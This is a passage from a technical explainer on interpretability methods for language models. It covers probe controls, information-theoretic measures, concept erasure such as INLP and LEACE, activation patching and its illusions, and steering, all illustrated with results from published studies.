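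| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large nonlinear ones learn the random labels almost as well. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random labels right. Hewitt and Liang found that small hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights could all improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes but didn't reliably improve selectivity.

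Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

A control task doesn't completely isolate the probe's contribution, because the probe must still be able to identify the word from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that trains a prompt to make the language model itself output the label. The method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap gave it the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although another test in the paper was more favorable to it.

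A control task that gives each word one random label tests whether a probe is memorising words. A probe could therefore have high selectivity while reading some other property that tends to occur with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, goes too far in interpreting high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself.

### Does a layer contain more than its input?

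Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation contains about a feature, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature's value, in bits, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has seen the activation vector. A network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about z than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, an ideal reader could also recover the text from the activations. The activations and the text would then contain exactly the same information about every feature, which we can conclude without fitting a probe.

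Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts produce different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this holds with probability 1 for the last token's vector in standard language models with smooth activation functions. The proof assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matches.

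Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's average cross-entropy loss in bits is at least H(z | h), so subtracting this loss from H(z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between z and h, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising its words.

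They did agree that probes need a baseline, and compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT to 0.23. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

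In some languages the estimated gain from BERT was negative because the probes had too few examples to extract everything. The true gain cannot be negative, since BERT's vector also identifies the word. This shows why mutual information is a weak goal for probing. It measures what an ideal reader could extract, and neither a probe nor the next layer is an ideal reader. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy information is to extract.

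### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provided one such definition. It replaces the ideal reader with the best reader from a chosen family V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Here H_V(z | h) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(z | h) that any reader in V can achieve, where p(z | h) is the probability the reader assigns to the correct label. H_V(z) is the same quantity for readers that don't receive h. If a feature is present in half the texts and the best linear probe always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, the usable information is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits.

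When V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. When V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R-squared times the feature's variance, apart from a constant factor that depends on the units. R-squared therefore measures usable information for a linear reader.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text already contains all the information, but decryption makes it available to readers who can't break the code.

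For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. One is 1 if the text is French and the other is 1 if it is a question, and otherwise they are 0. All four combinations are equally common. The XOR (exclusive or) of the two features is true if exactly one of them is present. A linear probe has no usable information about the XOR, since its best strategy is to give every text a probability of 1/2. If the next layer adds a third number, equal to 1 for French questions, then

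XOR = French + question − 2 × (French AND question)

and the usable information for a linear probe rises to 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along.

This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection, as long as researchers specify which readers they mean. But it doesn't rule out memorisation, because a linear probe that gets 71% of Hewitt and Liang's random labels right also extracts usable information about them.

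### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both how accurate a readout is and how much effort it takes to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct every label. A probe can reduce this number because labels it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send, but Bob also needs the probe to decode them.

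In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels have no compression and cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σⱼ log₂ p(zⱼ | hⱼ)

where the sum covers all later labels and p is the probability given by the probe trained on the blocks before. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. Coin-toss labels would take about 1,000 bits or more.

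The variational version sends the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β:

L = KL(β‖α) − (average over β of Σⱼ log₂ p(zⱼ | hⱼ))

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost in bits of specifying the weights. Weights that need little precision cost little.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. These are the results for the variational version:

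| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Description length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but encoding the random labels took 64% more bits. On the first layer, accuracy on the two sets of labels differed by less than six points, while description length differed by a factor of more than five. Of ten probe sizes tested on the word embeddings, eight gave higher accuracy on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real labels.

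Description length therefore needs less tuning than selectivity, but it still depends on the kind of probe and how it learns. It measures how hard it is for a researcher with labelled examples to extract a property, which may differ from the difficulty of extracting it in the next layer. The description will also be short if the label correlates strongly with an easily readable property, such as text length.

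### Readable XORs

Marks tested whether a language model makes features readable even when it has no obvious reason to compute them. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest. One feature was whether the text began with "Alice", and another was whether it contained "not". Their XOR has no natural meaning. A probe that can read only the two original features gets at most 75% of cases right, because a linear threshold can match the XOR on only three of the four combinations.

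Probes on the final full stop at layer 14 read this XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. Results were similar for texts that ended in a random choice of "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". When the negated and plain statements each had their own group's average activation vector subtracted, "not" became unreadable but the XOR remained readable.

Memorising cities can't explain why a probe could read the XOR of the speaker and "not". A statement and its negation have the same speaker but differ in "not", so they have opposite XOR labels, and a probe that memorised one label per city would get one of them wrong. The XOR of "not" and "true" was also readable, but it is weaker evidence because it is true exactly when the city is in the named country, which would be useful for the model to represent anyway.

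Marks then shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned. "Alice" and "not" stayed readable, but probe accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%, which suggests that training helps make the XOR readable.

It is less clear how general the finding is. Another researcher tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model, with 100,000 training examples. Accuracy was above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR. The researcher called the result preliminary and the setting not exactly comparable. In another test, on the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one checkpoint, 16,000 steps into training.

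### Why XORs might be readable

One explanation is that XORs are a by-product of interference between computations. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 when their features are present and −1 when they are absent. The average activation vector for each of the four combinations can always be written as

a₀ + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₁s₂a₁₂

The product s₁s₂ is −1 exactly when the XOR is true. The vector a₁₂ is zero only if each feature has the same effect whether or not the other is present, which is unlikely in a nonlinear network. For example, if one attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) carries both "Alice" and "not" to the full stop, the two share its attention, and the head may copy each more weakly when the other is present. If a₁₂ lies partly outside the plane of a₁ and a₂, a probe can read the XOR along that part, even if it is small, as long as the noise there is smaller.

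In a related explanation, which Marks found the most plausible, the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up. This would also explain the failure on shuffled weights, since a shuffled model computes nothing useful.

It may instead be useful for a network to compute many combinations of features in advance. If a linear probe can read two features and their XOR, it can also read every other true-or-false function of the two. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so they might compute a wide range of them. This is plausible for XORs with "not", which help determine whether a negated statement is true, but less plausible for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

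No model can make the XOR of every subset of its features linearly readable. If n features can occur in all combinations, this would take about 2^(n/2) dimensions or more, by a theorem of Jürgen Forster. With 5,120 dimensions, n can be at most 24. Language models represent far more features than that, so only a small share of the possible XORs can be linearly readable.

Readable XORs also make it puzzling that probes work on new kinds of text. If a researcher fits a probe for "French" using only statements, "French" and the XOR of "French" and "question" always agree in the training texts, so the probe learns to read both. On questions, the two always disagree. If the XOR's signal is r times as strong as that of "French" and noise is equal in all directions, the gap between the probe's average scores for French and other texts is proportional to 1 + r² for statements but 1 − r² for questions.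 If the two signals are equally strong, the gap on questions disappears and the probe does no better than chance there.

With r = 0.3 it shrinks only from 1.09 to 0.91, so a weaker signal for derived features would mostly resolve the puzzle. Marks found some evidence that the signal is weaker. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, though transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. Either explanation could account for weaker signals, because by-products tend to be small and training may devote less capacity to less useful features.

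### Random layers make every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues proved that an untrained layer can make combinations of features readable. In their theorem, a one-layer network receives m features as separate inputs, each either 0 or 1, with at most k present. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, and each neuron applies a ReLU to its weighted sum. For fixed k and ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of neurons is at least proportional to 1/ε², then with overwhelming probability the AND of every pair of features has a linear readout with error below ε.

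To read the AND of two features, average the neurons that give both features weights of the same sign, and subtract the average of the neurons that give them opposite signs. Suppose the weights have variance 1 and no other features are present:

1. If neither feature is present, every neuron outputs 0, so the difference is 0.
2. If one is present, both groups of neurons output about 0.40 on average, and the difference is about 0.
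3. If both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The averages are about 0.80 and 0.33, and the difference is about 0.47.

Dividing by 0.47 turns this into a readout of the AND. With 4,096 neurons, the typical error when one feature is present is about 0.04. Other active features add noise and shrink the difference. If the AND and the individual features are each readable to within ε, then by the formula given earlier the XOR is readable to within 4ε.

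A successful probe for a combined feature is therefore weak evidence that training created that feature, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues add that even a direction that explains 80% of a feature's variance may not be strong evidence that the network uses the feature, and they give the same warning about features found by sparse autoencoders.

The theorem is compatible with Marks's shuffled model, in which an XOR was not readable. The theorem assumes clean inputs to a single layer, whereas in Marks's model information about "Alice" and "not" had to reach the full stop through many layers of shuffled weights. The theorem also proves only that a readout exists. The proof constructs the readout using the network's weights, but a probe has to learn it from examples, and 2,400 may be too few if the signal is weak.

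### Labels that track something else

A probe may also read a real and useful feature other than the one the researcher intended. This happens when the labels correlate with another property, and more data from the same source won't fix it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas had to deal with position as a confound when they trained probes to predict which activation vectors, copied from a model's written-out reasoning, would lead to a correct answer. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position.

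They trained two kinds of control probe. For the origin control, they gave all vectors at the same position one random label, while keeping the overall success rate the same. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting the position. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position. A probe trained on these labels can still learn that early vectors succeed more often, but not which vectors at a given position succeed.

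Mehrafarin and Konstas measured selectivity as the difference in AUROC between the real probe and the control probe. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 on the Llama model and 0.263 on the Qwen model. This is good evidence that the probes read more than position. They could still be reading other correlated properties, such as question difficulty, because shuffling within a position mixes easy and hard questions.

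Usable information has a version for the same purpose, which *Data Checklist* (2024) uses to test datasets. If c is the other property, the quantity is

H_V(z | c) − H_V(z | c, h)

This measures how much the activations help a reader who already knows c. It is zero if the probe's success comes entirely from c. Like the within-position control, it works only for properties the researcher has thought to measure.

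### Controls to report

An untrained network is a useful baseline for most of these problems, but probes can be surprisingly accurate on one. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe for parts of speech was 91.3% accurate on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, which accounted for about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. For identifying types of phrase, such as noun phrases, the three figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so training mattered much more.

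Sparse autoencoders need a similar baseline. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

No single control covers every alternative explanation, so a careful study reports several:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out data with related examples on the same side of the split, and the numbers of examples and dimensions | A probe that has only fitted its training set |
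| The same search over layers and settings, repeated with shuffled labels | A lucky result from trying many probes |
| Random labels assigned by word, position or another repeated property | Memorisation of that property |
| A classifier that sees only simple properties of the input, such as word counts or length | Success that doesn't depend on the network's processing |
| An untrained or shuffled network with the same architecture | Readability that comes from the architecture alone |
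| Labels shuffled within groups that share a correlated property | A probe that reads that property instead of the feature |
| Accuracy at several training-set sizes, or description length | A readout that takes very many examples to learn |
| For a combined feature, the best score possible from its parts | A probe that reads only the parts |

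## How to test whether a network uses what a probe reads

Good controls can show that a probe reads a feature from the activations, but not that the network's later layers use it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation vector at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and compares the result with the original output.

If the output changes when we intervene on the activations, the network responds to that particular change. To conclude that it uses the feature, we also have to assume that the intervention changed the feature and little else, and that the network sometimes produces similar activations without intervention. Most disputes about these methods concern one of these assumptions.

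### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention projects out the probe's direction. If the readout vector b has length 1, the new activation vector is

h′ = h − ⟨b, h⟩b

and the readout along b is zero for every input.

Projecting out one direction is rarely enough to remove a feature, because several directions may each carry part of it. In the earlier example with h = t(1, 0) + s(1, 1) + noise, where t is French and s is formality, the best probe reads roughly along (1, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves both coordinates equal to t/2 + s plus noise. A new probe can still detect French from these coordinates with about 60% accuracy.

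*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to deal with this:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Project its readout vector out of every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

In the French example, the second round removes the only remaining direction, so formality disappears too. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would have removed French in one step and kept formality in the second coordinate. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word embeddings. One projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

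### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest linear edit that hides a feature from linear probes. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The method rests on a proof that these three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is convex.
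- The average activation vector is the same for every value of the feature.
- Every coordinate of the activation vector has zero covariance with the feature.

If every class has the same average activation vector, no linear probe can do better than a constant score under a convex loss. Replacing each activation vector with its class average can't increase the probe's average loss. After the replacement, the probe gives every input the same score, so its original loss was at least as high as that constant score's.

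For a feature with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − ⟨b, h − μ⟩Δ

where μ is the average activation vector, Δ is the difference of means, and b is the covariance-corrected readout vector S⁻¹Δ, scaled so that ⟨b, Δ⟩ = 1. LEACE therefore reads the feature with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. In the French example, it leaves the second coordinate alone and replaces the first with 0.5 plus 0.99 times the second. The mean squared change is 0.27, compared with 1.26 for setting the first coordinate to its average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations, erasing along a steering vector is the same as LEACE.

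In a test on BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict a person's gender better than chance after LEACE was applied. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out two limits of this guarantee. The guarantee covers convex losses but not AUROC. Suppose a readout is always 0 when the feature is absent, and when the feature is present, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing, yet the AUROC is 0.9 and a threshold of 1/2 classifies 95% of balanced examples correctly. A neuron in the next layer could apply such a threshold. The guarantee also holds only for the whole dataset, not for subsets of it. If French raises a readout in news articles and lowers it equally in recipes, the overall averages for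 French and non-French text match, but a probe fitted only to news could still read French.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each of six properties from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed. Before any intervention, with the word visible in the input, accuracy was about 94%. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

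| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
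| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes read phrase boundaries far better than the baseline, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used them in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't alter. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085, but six are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

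The evidence that BERT uses the other properties varies in strength. For the 12 parts of speech, INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by only 4 or 5. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much. With the word masked, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so the comparison provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in that case.

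Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. BERT's accuracy at predicting words recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing the relations had also removed other information.

*LEACE* repeats the experiment on parts of speech but removes only 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the feature partly readable. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP's peak effect at layer 6 may therefore have come from damage to other features.

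LEACE changes activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Each layer's eraser is fitted after the feature has been erased from the earlier layers, because those edits change the layer's input. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 13B raised its prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.66.

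This is good evidence that the model depends on something in those directions, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Scrubbing raised Pythia 6.9B's loss to 3.57, well above the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its overall frequency. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the altered activations probably disrupted other computations too. The random control can't rule this out, because random directions usually carry little of the variation that matters to the model.

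### When erasure removes too much or too little

Projecting out a probe's direction can make a network appear to use a feature it ignores. In the French example, the second coordinate originally carries only formality and noise. Projecting out (1, −1) changes it to t/2 + s plus noise. A later neuron that reads only this coordinate then starts responding to French, and its output changes because the intervention mixed the two features.

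Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may mix features even when one feature is enough to classify every example. Suppose the first coordinate stands for French and the second for formality. Two French texts have the values (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two non-French texts have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly. But a probe that maximises the distance from the threshold to the nearest example weights both coordinates equally, because this increases the distance from 1 to about 1.41. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same direction. Projecting out this direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which destroys that text's formality, and turns (3, −1) into (2, −2), which still shows that the text is French.

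Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers that didn't use a given concept. Afterwards, the classifiers either used it or became less accurate at their main task, so a fall in accuracy after INLP is weak evidence that the network used the concept. LEACE avoids the problem with the nearest examples because it relies on class averages. But if French texts tend to be more formal, Δ includes some formality, and LEACE will change that too.

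Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target feature, and selectivity is how little it changes others. They estimated both with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the features are independent. If an intervention is meant to remove a two-valued feature, the validation probe should then give each value a probability of 0.5. If it still gives one value 0.9, which is 0.4 too high, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

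They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The target was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other feature was the number of the noun just before the verb. These are the results for the final layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
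|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations across INLP's thresholds to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows a nonlinear probe's gradient to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the feature | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so the difference comes from replacing the feature's value instead of removing it. With most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

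The low completeness of removal may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal produces, and their probabilities may be unreliable on those activations. The researchers consider this a problem with removal itself, since the network didn't produce such activations in training either.

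Stronger interventions tend to be more complete but less selective, a trade-off that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also describes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures completeness and selectivity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and its own replacement method reached perfect completeness. Reporting both measures lets readers judge whether an intervention did what it was supposed to do, at least for the features the researchers checked.

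### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity with activity from another input, which avoids having to invent a vector for "no feature". To find where a model retrieves the location of a landmark, a researcher can:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation vector.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the same component's vector with the stored one.
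3. Check whether the model now says "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If replacing a component's vector with its vector from another prompt changes the network's answer, the vector carries information that can change the answer. The two vectors differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which feature was responsible. If the answer stays the same, the component may not matter for this task, or other components may carry the same information.

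To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the activation's component along v. Patching from input A into input B gives

h_B + (⟨v, h_A⟩ − ⟨v, h_B⟩)v

The test uses the same vector v to measure the difference between the inputs and to add that difference to the activations. A direction can therefore pass the test when one part of it picks up the difference and a separate part changes the output.

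### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes information from the input to the output.

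The activations are (5, 0, 5) for x = 5 and (1, 0, 1) for x = 1. Patching from the first into the second along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. Patching the first or second number alone would have left the output at 1. The patch along v carries information about the input from the disconnected number to the dormant one, a route the network never uses.

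Projecting out v has the same problem. It turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is then 0 for every input, so the network appears to depend on v. LEACE avoids this problem because it subtracts along the difference of means, which has no component in the dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the answer as intended. One was in the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found little contribution to the task, and the other was in the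 residual stream just after it.

For each direction, they also patched only the connected part. In the MLP, this is the part that affects the layer's output. In the residual stream, it is the part that three attention heads read when they copy the correct name. The table shows how much of the model's log-odds preference for the correct name each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

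| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. MLPs are especially prone to the illusion because GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected from the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found an even more effective direction.

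In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a direction the network uses. In the tiny network, the third number carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, because some changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel in the output. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

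The figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues rescale the connected part to length 1, which raises the output to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5, because its connected part is the same after rescaling. So neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network. The test can be more informative in a real MLP, which has hundreds of connected dimensions.

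Wu and colleagues also argue that an MLP direction that switches only 4.2% of answers captures nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the model's preference. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds reduces the average odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a substantial effect even though the answer rarely changes.

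A further experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, provides weaker evidence because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

The two groups mainly disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues are right that such directions are real facts about the network's geometry, but those facts don't show that the MLP normally carries the signal. There is strong evidence here that it doesn't, because patching the whole MLP failed to reproduce the effect, while random weights did. Both checks are worth running whenever a researcher finds a direction by optimisation.

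### Backup pathways

Interventions can also miss features that a network uses. Suppose one component writes a feature's nonnegative value z to the residual stream, and a later component writes ReLU(z − w), where w is the first component's output. Normally w = z, so the second component writes nothing. If a researcher erases the first component's output, the second writes z instead and the final output doesn't change, even though the network normally relies entirely on the first.

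In language models too, later components can become active when a researcher removes an earlier one (McGrath and colleagues, 2023, cited in Makelov and colleagues). GPT-2 Small has such backup attention heads for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct name.

A null result may not mean that the network ignores the feature, because later components can compensate for the one that was erased. Holding those later components at their original activations during the erasure shows the erased component's direct effect. Concept scrubbing instead erases the feature at every layer, but this increases the risk of damaging something else.

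### Steering

If steering with a "French" vector makes a model write in French, its later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not do so on ordinary inputs. In the tiny network, for example, adding 1 to h₂ raises the output by 2, even though h₂ is 0 on every real input.

Even if a probe succeeds and steering along the same direction changes the output, the network may not use what the probe reads. A probe along (1, 1, 0) reads x perfectly through h₁, while steering along the same vector changes the output through h₂. It helps to check that the steered activations stay within the range that real inputs produce, feature by feature where possible, and to test whether removing the natural variation along the direction weakens the behaviour.

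When steering fails, the researcher may have used the wrong strength or layer, or steered along the probe's weights (a filter) when the direction in which activations change with the feature (a pattern) would have worked. A failure along one vector is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the feature.

### Comparing the probe with the network's own readouts

Researchers can also compare the probe's readout vector with the gradient g of an output, such as the log-odds between two answers. A small change δ to the activations changes that output by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so g is the local readout vector of the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues calculated the gradient for the attention heads that choose between the names. Its cosine with the residual stream direction was 0.78, while the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. This supports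 their claim that the heads read that direction.

The angle between a probe's direction and the direction a neuron reads can be misleading. In the French example, one neuron might read the first coordinate and another the second. Each neuron's direction has a cosine of about 0.71 in absolute value with the probe's direction, (1, −1), but only the first neuron responds to French. The inner product of the gradient with the feature vector is a better measure, and it is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. This product measures how much the output changes when French increases by one and everything else stays the same.

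A gradient also doesn't measure how much a direction varies on real inputs, and it can change as the activations change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE twice, once by the inner product of each feature's decoder direction with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

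They then ablated sets of 16 features. Ablating the features ranked highest by the probe switched 6.1% of the model's answers, and ablating those ranked highest by the gradient switched 5.4%. The figure was 12.1% for features near the top of both rankings and 0.8% for random features. It was highest, at 17.6%, for features chosen by how much each contributed to the probe's score, which takes the feature's activity into account. For the network to use a direction, the direction has to vary on real inputs and affect the output, and neither ranking alone tests for both.

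The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads an activation vector from an intermediate layer by applying the network's final normalisation and output matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every possible next token. For a choice between a singular and a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probe's readout vector with the difference between the two words' output vectors.

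If the lens favours the right verb at layer 10, that layer holds the answer in a format the output matrix can read. This doesn't prove that the network uses it, because later layers may overwrite it. If the lens doesn't favour the right verb, later layers may still convert the feature to another format and use it, or use it for something that doesn't correspond to a single word.

### Six levels of claim

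Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a study might make about a feature. The first two need only a readout, while the last two need interventions.

| Level | Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain information about the feature | Some readout predicts it better than a baseline that doesn't see the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers its value accurately | That kind of readout reaches a chosen R-squared, such as 0.95, on new inputs |
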